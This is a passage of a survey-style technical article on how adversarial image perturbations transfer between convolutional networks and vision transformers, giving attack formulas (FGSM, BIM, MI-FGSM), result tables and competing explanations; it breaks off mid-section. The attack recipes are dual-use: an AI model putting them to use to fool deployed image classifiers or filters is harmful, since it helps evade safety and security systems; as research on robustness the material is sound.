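# Transfer of adversarial examples between vision transformers and convolutional networks, and the attacks that improve it

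## Adversarial examples, surrogate models and the two kinds of image classifier

An adversarial example is an input, in this subject nearly always an image, that someone has changed slightly so that a machine learning model mislabels it. In the best-known case, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), the image classifier GoogLeNet correctly labelled a photograph of a panda, then labelled it a gibbon with high confidence after a change too faint for a person to notice. Models misclassify adversarial examples far more often than images with random noise, even when the noise is much larger than the adversarial change, as Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio note in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016).

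An adversarial example that fools one model often fools others, including models with a different design or different training data. Researchers call this transfer, and it matters for security because an attacker can prepare the image on one model and use it against another that they cannot inspect. But adversarial examples transfer poorly between the two dominant designs for image classification, the convolutional neural network (CNN) and the newer vision transformer (ViT). Since about 2021, researchers have measured this gap, tried to explain it and built attacks that narrow it.

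### The threat model

A threat model specifies what the attacker may change and what the attacker knows. The limit on change is called the perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon). A colour image stores three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, each between 0 and 255, and the attacker may change each of them by at most ε. This limit is written ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε, where x is the original image, x′ is the altered one and the norm is the largest change to any single number. The usual budget is 16, about 6% of the range. Kurakin and colleagues kept to ε ≤ 16 in most of their experiments because people perceive such changes as slight noise, if at all. Papers that rescale pixel values to between 0 and 1 write the same budget as 16/255.

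The budget caps the size of each change but not the number of changes, and Goodfellow and colleagues argued that this is enough to explain the vulnerability. A linear model multiplies each of n input values by a weight and adds up the results. If the attacker moves every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum shifts by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so many tiny shifts in the same direction add up to a large one. Random noise shifts the sum in both directions and mostly cancels. Neural networks are not linear, but designers build them from nearly linear parts because those are easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues took the success of their simple attack as evidence that these parts are linear enough for the argument to apply.

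An attacker with white-box access has the model's architecture and weights and can compute its gradients, which show how the output would respond to a small change in each pixel. Black-box access is anything less. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reserves the term for attackers who can only observe the model's outputs, while *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) also uses it for attackers with no access at all, which covers transfer attacks. In a transfer attack, the attacker makes the adversarial example with the gradients of a surrogate model, to which they have white-box access, and then submits the image to the target. Unlike other black-box attacks, which query the target many times and adjust the image according to its scores or labels, a transfer attack needs no queries.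 The experiments below are mostly untargeted, which means that any wrong label counts as a success.

### Three basic attacks

Training a classifier means adjusting its weights to lower a loss J(x, y), typically the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label y. An attack holds the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels to raise the same loss. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, does this in a single step:

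x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

Here ∇ₓJ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and the sign function keeps only its direction, +1 or −1, for each value. With ε = 16, almost every value in the image moves up or down by exactly 16.

The basic iterative method (BIM), which Kurakin and colleagues introduced and which many later papers call I-FGSM, takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient at each:

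x′₀ = x,  x′ₜ₊₁ = clip(x′ₜ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(x′ₜ, y)))

The clip operation moves any value more than ε from the original back to the limit. The standard setting is ε = 16, with T = 10 steps and a step size of α = ε/T = 1.6. Ten steps of 1.6 add up to 16, so a pixel value reaches the limit only if the gradient keeps the same sign throughout. If the sign is positive at seven steps and negative at three, the value ends up only 6.4 above where it started. Kurakin and colleagues themselves used α = 1, with 20 steps at this budget. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) describes projected gradient descent (PGD) as BIM with clipping and a random starting point near the original image.

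MI-FGSM adds momentum to BIM. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, replaced the current gradient with a running total g, which starts at zero:

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇ₓJ(x′ₜ, y) / ‖∇ₓJ(x′ₜ, y)‖₁

x′ₜ₊₁ = x′ₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁)

The division rescales each gradient so that its absolute values sum to one, because raw gradients vary a lot in size from step to step. The decay factor μ sets how much of the running total carries over to the next step. Setting μ = 0 gives BIM, and the usual μ = 1 adds up all the rescaled gradients so far. Suppose the rescaled gradient for one pixel value is +3, +2 and −1 over three steps, in arbitrary units. BIM moves that value up twice and then down, while MI-FGSM moves it up all three times because the running total is still +4 at the third step.

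Wang and colleagues ran the three attacks in the standard setting on ResNet-50, a widely used CNN. The table gives the percentage of the resulting images that ResNet-50, two other CNNs and a ViT each misclassified.

| Attack | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | VGG-16 (CNN) | Inception-v3 (CNN) | ViT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM | 49.2 | 54.6 | 32.8 | 11.9 |
| BIM | 99.6 | 36.5 | 17.7 | 7.5 |
| MI-FGSM | 99.9 | 57.9 | 37.4 | 14.5 |

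BIM almost always fools its own surrogate, while FGSM fails half the time, yet BIM transfers worse to all three targets. Dong and colleagues explain this by analogy with training. FGSM takes the gradient at the original image and extrapolates in a straight line, but the loss does not stay linear over a distance of 16, so the result "underfits" even the surrogate. BIM overfits the surrogate, much as a model can overfit its training data. It recomputes the gradient at every step and reaches a point where the surrogate's loss is very high, but that high loss may be specific to the surrogate. Different classifiers draw similar but not identical boundaries between classes around a given image, and greedy steps easily end in a small region of error that other models don't share.

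Two measurements by Dong and colleagues support this account. As they raised the number of steps from 1 to 10, BIM's success against other models gradually fell, while MI-FGSM's stayed high. Successive steps also pointed in more similar directions under MI-FGSM, as expected if momentum carries the image past the pockets. Dong and colleagues also mention another possible explanation, that steadier directions make the total perturbation larger within the same ε. The pixel that BIM changed by 6.4 might change by 16 with momentum, and the larger size alone may improve transfer. Their experiments do not separate the two explanations.

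BIM sometimes transfers better than FGSM. *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2021) averaged results over four vision transformer surrogates. BIM had a higher success rate than FGSM against all eight transformer targets (33.5% versus 22.1% on DeiT-B, for instance) and a lower one against all seven CNN targets (17.9% versus 20.8% on Inception-v3). This fits the explanation that BIM overfits to its surrogate if some of the quirks it exploits are common to transformers, but comparing averages cannot establish that they are.

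### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

A CNN slides small filters across the image. Each filter is a grid of learned weights, often 3 by 3, that outputs a weighted sum of the values beneath it, using the same weights at every position. The next layer applies its own filters to those outputs. With 3 by 3 filters, a value in the first layer depends on a 3 by 3 patch of pixels, and a value in the second depends on a 5 by 5 patch. This patch is the value's receptive field, and it widens with depth, faster if the network also reduces the resolution between layers. Information from opposite corners of the image is combined only in the later layers.

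ResNets, the CNNs most often used as surrogates, also have skip connections. A block of layers F receives an input z and outputs z + F(z), so the skip connection carries z past F unchanged. When an attacker computes gradients backwards through the network, the gradients also have two routes at each block, through F or around it.

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer et al., 2020) introduced the vision transformer, which processes images using a design that was already standard for text, with as few changes as possible. The model cuts the image into square patches. A 224 × 224 pixel image with 16 × 16 pixel patches gives 224 × 224 / 16² = 196 patches, each holding 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers. A learned linear map turns each patch into a vector, called a token, and the model adds a learned position vector to encode the patch's location. The model also puts an extra token, the class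 token, at the front of the sequence. This token corresponds to no patch, and the classifier uses its final state to predict the label.

The 197 tokens then pass through a stack of identical layers. The Base size has 12 layers, and papers call it ViT-B/16 when the patches are 16 pixels wide. Each layer consists of self-attention, in which tokens exchange information, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small two-layer network that processes each token separately. Both parts have skip connections around them, as in a ResNet.

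Self-attention is where the main difference from a CNN lies. Stack the tokens as the rows of a matrix Z. Three learned weight matrices turn Z into queries Q = ZW^Q, keys K = ZW^K and values V = ZW^V. Then

A = softmax(QKᵀ/√d),  output = AV

where d is the length of each query and key vector. The entry of QKᵀ in row i and column j measures how well the query of token i matches the key of token j. Dividing by √d keeps these scores in a moderate range, and the softmax turns each row into positive numbers that sum to one. These are the attention weights. Row i of the output is then a weighted average of all the value vectors, with the weights in row i of A. Each layer runs several such operations in parallel, called heads; ViT-B has 12, with d = 64, and a further learned matrix combines their outputs.

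In this formula, the tokens determine both V, the content to be averaged, and A, the weights. Changing a pixel can therefore alter the output by changing what a token contributes or how much weight each token gives the others. Gradients flow back through both V and A, and one of the main attacks on transformers blocks the gradients through A.

In a CNN, locality and the two-dimensional layout of the image are built into every layer, as Dosovitskiy and colleagues note. In a ViT, only the MLPs are local. Self-attention is global, and the model has to learn nearly all spatial relations from data. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that some heads in the lowest layers already attend to most of the image, while others attend mainly to nearby patches. Because ViTs lack the built-in structure of CNNs, they need more training data. When trained on ImageNet alone (1.3 million images) without strong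 regularisation, the transformers in that study were a few percentage points less accurate than ResNets of similar size, and they overtook the ResNets only after pre-training on much larger sets. So a ViT and a CNN in a transfer experiment may differ in training data as well as design. The two families also overlap. Dosovitskiy and colleagues tested hybrids that feed the output of a CNN into a transformer, and several of the "vision transformers" in later studies contain convolutions.

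Developers can adversarially train either kind of network by generating adversarial examples against its current weights at every training step and adding them, with their correct labels, to the training data. The resulting resistance can be limited to the type of attack used in training. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) trained an Inception-v3 network on one-step examples and raised its accuracy on such examples at ε = 16 from 29.5% to 73.9%, but a network with the same training classified only 1.5% of images correctly under an iterative attack.

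### Counting a successful transfer

The transfer success rate is the share of adversarial examples that the target misclassifies. For n adversarial examples x′ᵢ with correct labels yᵢ and a target f, it is the number of examples for which f(x′ᵢ) ≠ yᵢ, divided by n. Papers also call it the attack success rate, fooling rate or transferability.

The definition does not specify which images to count, and papers differ. Wang and colleagues divide by all the adversarial examples in their set. Dong and colleagues, and Wei and colleagues after them, start from images that every model in the study classifies correctly. Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk (2021), in *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*, choose a new set of 1,000 images for each pair of models, all classified correctly by both, and report the best result from three attacks. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer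 Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) removes only the images that the target model misclassified before the attack.

Measured success rates can depend a good deal on whether the test includes only images that the target classifies correctly before the attack. A target that is 78% accurate on clean images misclassifies the other 22% without any attack, so without this filter a useless attack would score about 22%. This may account for part of some of the high success rates against defended models. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, FGSM, BIM and MI-FGSM scored 40.0%, 39.7% and 40.6% against an adversarially trained target. The three attacks differ much more elsewhere, so they probably didn't cause most of these errors, and the target was probably misclassifying many of the images anyway.

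Kurakin and colleagues, in their paper on adversarial training, scored a transfer experiment in two ways. They made adversarial examples on one Inception-v3 network and tested them on a second with the same design but different random starting weights. Among images that the first network classified correctly before the attack and misclassified after it, FGSM transferred 56% of the time and BIM 46%. Over all images, the second network's error rates were 52% for FGSM and 51% for BIM, so FGSM's lead shrank from ten points to one. For an iterative attack that steers the image towards the class the model considers least likely, the rate was 13% by the first method and 32% by the second.

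## Pairwise measurements of transfer between model families

Researchers measure transfer between CNNs and ViTs by making adversarial examples on each model in a group and testing them on all the others. They put the results in a table with a row for each surrogate and a column for each target. The table shows whether examples transfer better within a family than between families, and whether they transfer as easily from ViTs to CNNs as from CNNs to ViTs.

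### ImageNet transfer in both directions

Mahmood and colleagues published one of the first tables of this kind in 2021. For ImageNet they used three ViTs, two ResNets and two Big Transfer (BiT) models, which are CNNs built like ResNets. The ViTs and BiT models were pretrained on ImageNet-21K, which is much larger than the standard ImageNet training set, and then fine-tuned. The ResNets did not have this pretraining. ViT-L/16 is a larger ViT with 24 layers, and the version marked 512 takes images 512 pixels wide instead of 224. BiT-152x4 is deeper than BiT-50x1 and has four times as many channels per layer.

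For each pair, Mahmood and colleagues kept the best result from FGSM, PGD and MI-FGSM, at a budget of 0.062 on a scale of 0 to 1, which is almost exactly 16 out of 255. These are the success rates in percent, with the surrogates in the rows:

| Surrogate | ResNet-50 | ResNet-152 | BiT-50x1 | BiT-152x4 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/16 | ViT-L/16 (512) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | – | 86.7 | 55.3 | 24.4 | 23.8 | 18.8 | 24.7 |
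| ResNet-152 | 89.4 | – | 54.1 | 26.8 | 25.9 | 22.1 | 26.6 |
| BiT-50x1 | 24.7 | 18.7 | – | 24.9 | 9.8 | 8.4 | 11.8 |
| BiT-152x4 | 15.1 | 12.0 | 28.0 | – | 8.2 | 7.6 | 13.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | 44.0 | 40.1 | 40.8 | 27.4 | – | 89.1 | 39.6 |
| ViT-L/16 | 43.7 | 40.8 | 40.0 | 26.9 | 90.9 | – | 64.5 |
| ViT-L/16 (512) | 28.4 | 23.2 | 34.3 | 26.3 | 28.0 | 43.4 | – |

The table's caption puts the surrogates in the rows, but a sentence in the paper's text puts them in the columns. The caption must be right, because the figures that Mahmood and colleagues go on to quote only fit that reading. For instance, they write that ViT-L/16 misclassified 11.8% of the ImageNet examples made on BiT-50x1, and 11.8 is in the BiT-50x1 row. Treating the columns as the surrogates would reverse the direction of the gap.

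Transfer is very high between similar models. Examples made on ResNet-50 fooled ResNet-152 86.7% of the time, and examples made on ViT-B/16 fooled ViT-L/16 89.1% of the time. Between the families, transfer falls by half or more, and it is lower from convolutional networks to ViTs than in the other direction. Examples made on ViT-B/16 fooled ResNet-50 44.0% of the time, but those made on ResNet-50 fooled ViT-B/16 only 23.8% of the time. Averaged over the two 224-pixel ViTs and the two ResNets, the rates are 42% from ViT to ResNet and 23% from ResNet to ViT. With BiT models in place of ResNets and all three ViTs, the rates are 33% from ViT to BiT and 10% from BiT to ViT. With 1,000 images per pair, the margin of error on each figure is at most about three points, so chance cannot explain differences of this size.

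Reversing the direction changes both the surrogate and the target, and the asymmetry seems to arise both because ViTs are better surrogates and because these CNNs are easier to fool. With ResNet-50 as the target, ViT-B/16 was a much better surrogate (44.0%) than BiT-50x1 (24.7%), a CNN of the same depth as ResNet-50. ResNet-50 also appears to be more fragile than ViT-B/16. When Mahmood and colleagues attacked each model directly with FGSM, ResNet-50 classified 11.8% of the images correctly, compared with 23.1% for ViT-B/16.

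Some pairs within a family also transfer badly. ViT-B/16's examples fooled the 512-pixel ViT-L/16 only 39.6% of the time, less often than they fooled ResNet-50. Examples from the 512-pixel ViT-L/16 fooled ViT-B/16 28.0% of the time, barely above the 25.9% for examples from ResNet-152. Transfer between ViT-B/16 and the 224-pixel ViT-L/16 is around 90% both ways, so the extra depth of ViT-L/16 is not the reason. The resolution, or something that comes with it, seems to matter. A 512-pixel image gives 1,024 patches instead of 196, and an image made for one size must be resized before the other model can use it, which may damage a perturbation tuned to individual pixels. The asymmetry with the ResNets also disappears for the 512-pixel model, with transfer averaging about 26% in each direction.

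The two BiT models share a design and a pretraining set, yet adversarial examples transferred between them only 24.9% and 28.0% of the time, depending on the direction. Mahmood and colleagues acknowledged that low transfer between model types is only a trend, but considered it reliable enough to build a defence that pairs a ViT with a BiT model.

### Other data sets and budgets

Mahmood and colleagues repeated the experiment with half the perturbation budget on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of very small images with 10 and 100 classes. This time they also trained a second copy of each model, and transfer between the two copies gives a rough upper limit for transfer between different models. Adversarial examples made on ResNet-56 fooled its second copy 85.9% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 70.8% on CIFAR-100. For ViT-B/16, the rate was above 99% on both.

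On CIFAR-10 the asymmetry has the same direction as on ImageNet. The average over three ViTs and two ResNets is 16% from ViT to ResNet and 7% the other way. On CIFAR-100 it reverses, with 11% from ViT to ResNet and 20% from ResNet to ViT. The model designs, the attacks and the budget were the same in both cases, so the direction of the asymmetry has to depend on something else as well, such as the data or how well each model learned it. (The ResNets were only 72% and 74% accurate on CIFAR-100, while the ViTs were above 91%.)

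Pretraining might explain the ImageNet asymmetry, since the ViTs had it and the ResNets did not. Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification*, removed that difference by pairing ViTs with ResNets trained on the same data. They used four pairs at each of three levels of training data: ImageNet alone (1.3 million images), ImageNet-21K (12.8 million) and JFT-300M (300 million). They attacked 1,000 images with eight steps of PGD and a budget of one grey level (ε = 1).

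These tiny perturbations cut the surrogates' own accuracy to between 2% and 25% but barely affected models from the other family. Examples made on ViTs lowered ResNet accuracy by 1.4 points on average, and examples made on ResNets lowered ViT accuracy by 0.5 points. The loss was larger from ViT to ResNet in all twelve pairs, so unequal pretraining is probably not the whole cause of the asymmetry. In the closest pair, however, the losses were 1.4 and 1.3 points, a difference of one image. Bhojanapalli and colleagues did not test transfer within a family, and at such a small perturbation budget, examples might transfer just as badly from one ResNet to another.

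A more recent measurement used the usual budget of 16. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, made examples on three small CNNs and a small ViT (ViT-Tiny) and tried them on seven large CNNs and ViT-B/16. Their attack, momentum integrated gradients (MIG), averages the gradient over a series of copies of the image that run from nearly black to full brightness, and then adds momentum as MI-FGSM does. Its inventors meant it to transfer between CNNs and ViTs, so the gap is probably narrower here than it would be with a basic attack. Awad and colleagues reported the target's remaining accuracy on 2,000 images. The table averages their results for models with ordinary training:

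| Surrogates | Seven CNN targets | ViT-B/16 target |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (clean images) | 77.5 | 83.8 |
| Three small CNNs | 27.3 | 52.4 |
| ViT-Tiny | 41.1 | 33.9 |

Both kinds of target lose more accuracy to attacks from their own family. Transfer between the families is slightly asymmetric. ViT-Tiny's examples lowered the CNNs' accuracy by 36 points on average, while the small CNNs' examples lowered ViT-B/16's by 31 points. The asymmetry also depends on which CNN is the surrogate, since examples from EfficientNet-B0, the strongest of the three, lowered ViT-B/16's accuracy by 40 points.

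EfficientNetV2-L, a CNN with about the same clean accuracy as ViT-B/16, was nearly as robust in this experiment. It kept 46.9%, 39.5% and 60.4% accuracy on adversarial examples made with the three small CNNs, while ViT-B/16 kept 53.1%, 43.9% and 60.4%. The other CNN targets all had lower clean accuracy, and most lost much more accuracy under attack. Part of the apparent gap between families may therefore be due to differences in the targets' clean accuracy.

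The next table lists the averages for the two directions. The first three rows give success rates and the last two give points of accuracy lost, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Experiment | ViT to CNN | CNN to ViT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mahmood and colleagues, ImageNet, 224-pixel ViTs and ResNets | 42% | 23% |
| Mahmood and colleagues, CIFAR-10, ViTs and ResNets | 16% | 7% |
| Mahmood and colleagues, CIFAR-100, ViTs and ResNets | 11% | 20% |
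| Bhojanapalli and colleagues, ImageNet, ε = 1 | 1.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Awad and colleagues, ImageNet, ε = 16 | 36 points | 31 points |

### Similarity across 69 models

With seven or eight models, it is hard to tell which of their many differences affects transfer. Hwang, Han and colleagues (2022) compared 69 ImageNet classifiers, or 2,346 pairs, in *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability*. They included only models with accuracies of 79% to 83%, and excluded models that were trained on extra data, were trained to copy another model's outputs, or used unusually small or large input images. This removes some of the differences that complicate the earlier tables.

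They attacked 5,000 images with 50 steps of PGD at ε = 8 and turned the results into a score for each pair, called Similarity by Attack Transferability (SAT):

SAT(A, B) = log max{ εₛ, 100 · (1 / 2|X_AB|) · Σ [ 𝟙(A(x_B) ≠ y) + 𝟙(B(x_A) ≠ y) ] }

The sum runs over X_AB, the set of images that both models classify correctly. x_A and x_B are the adversarial examples made on models A and B. Each 𝟙 is 1 if the other model misclassifies the example and 0 otherwise, so the quantity after the comma is the average of the two transfer success rates, in percent. The small constant εₛ (unrelated to the budget) keeps the logarithm defined when no examples transfer. If every example transfers in both directions, the score is log 100, or about 4.6.

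Because the score averages the two directions, it doesn't show any difference between them. In the ImageNet table, adversarial examples transfer between ViT-B/16 and ResNet-50 44.0% of the time in one direction and 23.8% in the other. The average is 33.9% and the score is 3.52, the same as for two models with a transfer rate of 33.9% in both directions.

The choice of attack made little difference to the scores. On a sample of eight models, scores from PGD and from AutoAttack, a stronger attack, had a correlation of 0.98. MI-FGSM also gave consistent results.

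Hwang and colleagues then looked for the design features that predict the score. They described each model by 13 features, such as its basic architecture, activation function and first layer, and trained a regression model to predict a pair's score from the features on which the two models differ. To see how much a feature mattered, they shuffled its values and measured how much the predictions changed. Basic architecture (CNN, transformer and so on) mattered most. The design of the first layer and the input resolution mattered about as much as normalisation, the activation function and the presence of attention layers. Depthwise convolution, which needs less computation than standard convolution, hardly mattered.

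This ranking is uncertain because some of the features nearly always occur together, which gives a regression little basis for separating their effects. All ten models that Hwang and colleagues label as transformers use layer normalisation and the GELU activation function. Of the models they label as CNNs, only ConvNeXt-T uses both.

Hwang and colleagues also sorted the models into ten clusters by their scores, having fixed the number ten in advance. Much of the result follows the families. ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and several of their variants form one cluster, and most of the plain ViTs with 16-pixel patches form another. The cases that break the pattern are more informative:

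- The cluster of plain ViTs also contains ResMLP-S24 and gMLP-S. These models cut the image into 16-pixel patches as a ViT does, but they mix information between patches without standard self-attention.
- ViT-B/32, a ViT with 32-pixel patches, ended up with several CNNs, including a variant of ResNet-101, and a hybrid of a ResNet and a ViT.
- ConvNeXt-T, which has no attention at all, joined Swin-T, a transformer that computes attention within local windows. Both start by cutting the image into 4-pixel patches, and they share the same normalisation and activation function.

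The first and third of these groupings suggest that the way a model first processes the image has a large effect of its own, and that attention may not be the main difference between the families. But ConvNeXt's developers also trained it with a recipe close to Swin's, so the shared cluster may partly reflect training.

In *The Scissors Effect*, Jiang and Chen (2026) ran MI-FGSM on an ordinary ResNet-50 at ε = 16 and tested the examples on four other models. The success rates were 51.9% on Inception-v3, 48.3% on ConvNeXt-B, 40.9% on Swin-B and 34.9% on ViT-B/16. The examples transferred to ConvNeXt almost as well as to the older CNN, and Swin fell between the CNNs and the ViT. These rates count all 1,000 images, including those that the target misclassified before the attack, which probably raises the figure for Inception-v3, the oldest and least accurate of the four.

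### Architecture or training

A table of transfer rates between existing models can show that low transfer is correlated with differences in architecture, but not that architecture causes it, because models from different families usually also differ in pretraining data, input resolution and training recipe. For instance, BiT-50x1 and ResNet-50 have similar layouts, yet in the first table, adversarial examples generated on BiT-50x1 fooled ResNet-50 only 24.7% of the time.

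Hwang and colleagues tested the effect of training by keeping the architecture fixed. They collected three increasingly varied groups of models for each of two architectures, ResNet-50 and ViT-S (a small ViT). Models in the first group differed only in their random starting weights. Those in the second also differed in two training settings, learning rate and weight decay. Those in the third differed in training method as well, including heavier data augmentation, training without labels, and, for ResNet-50, training on about a billion extra images. The table gives the average score within each group, with the equivalent success rate in brackets.

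| What differs between the models | ResNet-50 | ViT-S |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random starting weights | 4.23 (69%) | 4.21 (67%) |
| Starting weights, learning rate and weight decay | 4.05 (57%) | 4.22 (68%) |
| All of these and the training method | 3.27 (26%) | 3.44 (31%) |

The average score over all 69 architectures was 2.73, which corresponds to a transfer rate of about 15%. Hwang and colleagues conclude that architecture creates more diversity than training does, and the scores support that ordering. But training also has a very large effect. Adversarial examples transfer between two ResNet-50s that differ only in their starting weights about 69% of the time. The rate falls to 26% when their settings and training methods also differ, and by only another 11 points when the architecture differs too.

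The 2.73 also does not isolate the effect of architecture because, as Hwang and colleagues point out, the 69 models also differ in their starting weights, their settings and, to some extent, their training methods. Two other biases work in the opposite direction. The training methods in the test were deliberately more varied than those among the 69 models, and the average of 2.73 includes many pairs from the same family. The score for CNN–ViT pairs alone would probably be lower.

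A smaller result from Mahmood and colleagues supports the same point about pretraining. In one of their CIFAR-10 experiments, the attacker trains a surrogate on 10% of the training data, using labels obtained by querying the target, ViT-L/16. The target still classified 92.4% of the adversarial examples correctly when the surrogate was a ViT-B/32 trained from random weights, but only 53.0% when the same surrogate had been pretrained on ImageNet-21K, like the target. With VGG-16, a CNN, as the surrogate, the figure was 84.4%, so the ViT without pretraining was a worse surrogate than the CNN. It was probably also a worse classifier, since ViTs learn poorly from small data sets, and the experiment does not show whether pretraining helped by making the two models more alike or just by making the surrogate more accurate.

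The missing experiment is one that changes the architecture and keeps the training the same. *Evolving Architectures with Gradient Misalignment toward Low Adversarial Transferability* (Operiano, Pora and colleagues, 2021) came close with small CNNs. It searched for networks that adversarial examples made on a trained ResNet-34 would not fool. Every new network was trained with an extra loss term that penalised input gradients pointing in the same direction as the ResNet-34's. An evolutionary search changed the architecture by adding, editing or deleting blocks of layers. It scored each network by the lower of its accuracy on clean images and its accuracy on the ResNet-34's adversarial examples, and kept a new network if it scored higher than the most similar network in the current population.

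Networks with the evolved architectures resisted the transferred examples much better than a network with the original architecture and the same extra loss term. The advantage held on MNIST and KMNIST, two sets of handwritten characters, although the search had used only CIFAR-10. It also held against examples made on other CNNs, such as VGG and DenseNet. So changing the architecture alone can lower transfer, at least when training already pushes the gradients apart. But Operiano and colleagues selected these architectures for low transfer, so their results give little evidence about the differences that arise when designers aim only for accuracy. Their search also covered only convolutional networks and did not test the effect of replacing convolution with self-attention.

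## Theories of why transfer fails, and tests of them

The most precise explanation proposed is that adversarial examples transfer when the surrogate (the attacker's model) and the target have similar input gradients. Based on this idea, Operiano and colleagues lowered transfer by training networks whose input gradients pointed away from the surrogate's. Other researchers hold that CNNs and ViTs rely on different patterns in images, or that attacks exploit quirks of the surrogate. Most of the experiments used only CNNs, so applying their results to the gap between CNNs and ViTs usually requires an extra assumption.

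### Gradient alignment

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, measure transfer by the target's loss on the adversarial example. Write g for the gradient of the target's loss at the original image and ĝ for the surrogate's. If the perturbation δ is small, the target's loss is close to its linear approximation:

J(x + δ) ≈ J(x) + Σᵢ δᵢ · gᵢ

The attacker cannot compute g, so they choose δ to raise the surrogate's loss instead. With a limit of ε on each pixel value, the best choice under the same approximation is δᵢ = ε · sign(ĝᵢ), which is the FGSM step. Substituting it gives the rise in the target's loss:

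ΔJ ≈ ε · Σᵢ sign(ĝᵢ) · gᵢ

Each pixel value adds the size of its target gradient if the two models agree on the sign, and subtracts it if they disagree. A direct attack on the target gets every sign right and raises the loss by ε · Σᵢ |gᵢ|, the most that any perturbation within the budget can achieve. For an image with only four pixel values, the sums might look like this:

| Pixel value | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Total |
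| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Surrogate gradient | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | |
| Target gradient | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.2 | |
| Rise in target loss, transfer attack | +0.3ε | −0.1ε | −0.2ε | +0.2ε | 0.2ε |
| Rise in target loss, direct attack | +0.3ε | +0.1ε | +0.2ε | +0.2ε | 0.8ε |

The transfer attack has a quarter of the effect of the direct one. If the models swap roles, the transfer attack produces a rise of (0.5 − 0.2 − 0.1 + 0.4)ε = 0.6ε, against 1.2ε for a direct attack. With the same pair of gradients, the transfer attack's effect is therefore three times as large in one direction as in the other.

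The source of this asymmetry is easier to see if ε limits the length of the whole perturbation (its ℓ₂ norm) instead of each pixel value. Demontis and colleagues show that the rise is then

ΔJ ≈ ε · cos θ · ‖g‖₂

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. The angle is the same in both directions, so any asymmetry must come from ‖g‖₂, the size of the target's gradient. In the example cos θ is 0.66 and the gradients have lengths 0.42 and 0.68, which gives 0.28ε one way and 0.45ε the other. With a limit on each pixel value, the share of the direct attack's effect can differ between directions too, as it does above (a quarter and a half).

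To test the theory, Demontis and colleagues trained small classifiers, including support vector machines, logistic regression and networks with two hidden layers, to tell handwritten 8s from 9s. They trained the surrogates and the targets on separate sets of 5,900 images. Within each type of classifier, the more strongly regularised version had smaller input gradients and resisted direct attacks better. Examples transferred better when the surrogate's gradients aligned more closely with the target's. The experiments included no ViTs, and Demontis and colleagues warn against comparing gradient sizes between different types of model. A model's loss gradient depends partly on how confident the model is, and confidence can change without changing any label.

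*Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022) reports a similar pattern for larger networks. It used ResNets, VGG-16 and Inception-v3 as surrogates and targets for one another, and found that examples with larger input gradients on the target transferred better, whichever of nine attack methods produced them. This evidence is weaker if, as the description suggests, the gradients were measured at the adversarial examples. The gradient of the usual classification loss is close to zero when a model is confidently right and larger when it is wrong, so a large gradient there may be a result of successful transfer rather than its cause.

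Operiano and colleagues changed the alignment directly, through the extra loss term, so their experiment provides more than a correlation. But that term worked much better with the evolved architectures, which means alignment was not the only thing that changed.

The derivation also relies on a linear approximation of the loss, which is poor at the usual budget. FGSM would be the optimal direct attack if the loss were linear, yet at ε = 16 it fooled its own surrogate only about half the time. For an iterative attack, the formula applies at best to each small step, using the gradients at the current image. Two models with similar gradients at the original image may have different ones ten steps later.

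### Shared non-robust features

Gradient alignment does not explain why separately trained models have similar gradients. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) attributes the similarity to the data. It defines a feature as any function f from images to numbers, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, so that the average of y · f(x) is positive. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive after an attacker has changed each image, within the budget, to make y · f as low as possible. A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a model will use faint predictive patterns as readily as ears or tails. Models trained on similar data tend to learn the same faint patterns, so a perturbation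 that alters those patterns can fool all of them.

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether such features exist by building a training set in which only those features reliably predicted the labels. For each training image, they chose a different class as a target and used an ordinary classifier's gradients to perturb the image slightly until that classifier assigned it to the target class. They then relabelled the image as the target class. To a person, the new images look almost unchanged and their labels look wrong. The researchers trained a new classifier on this set and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled images.

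| Training set | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Restricted ImageNet test accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, target class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, target class fixed by the original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

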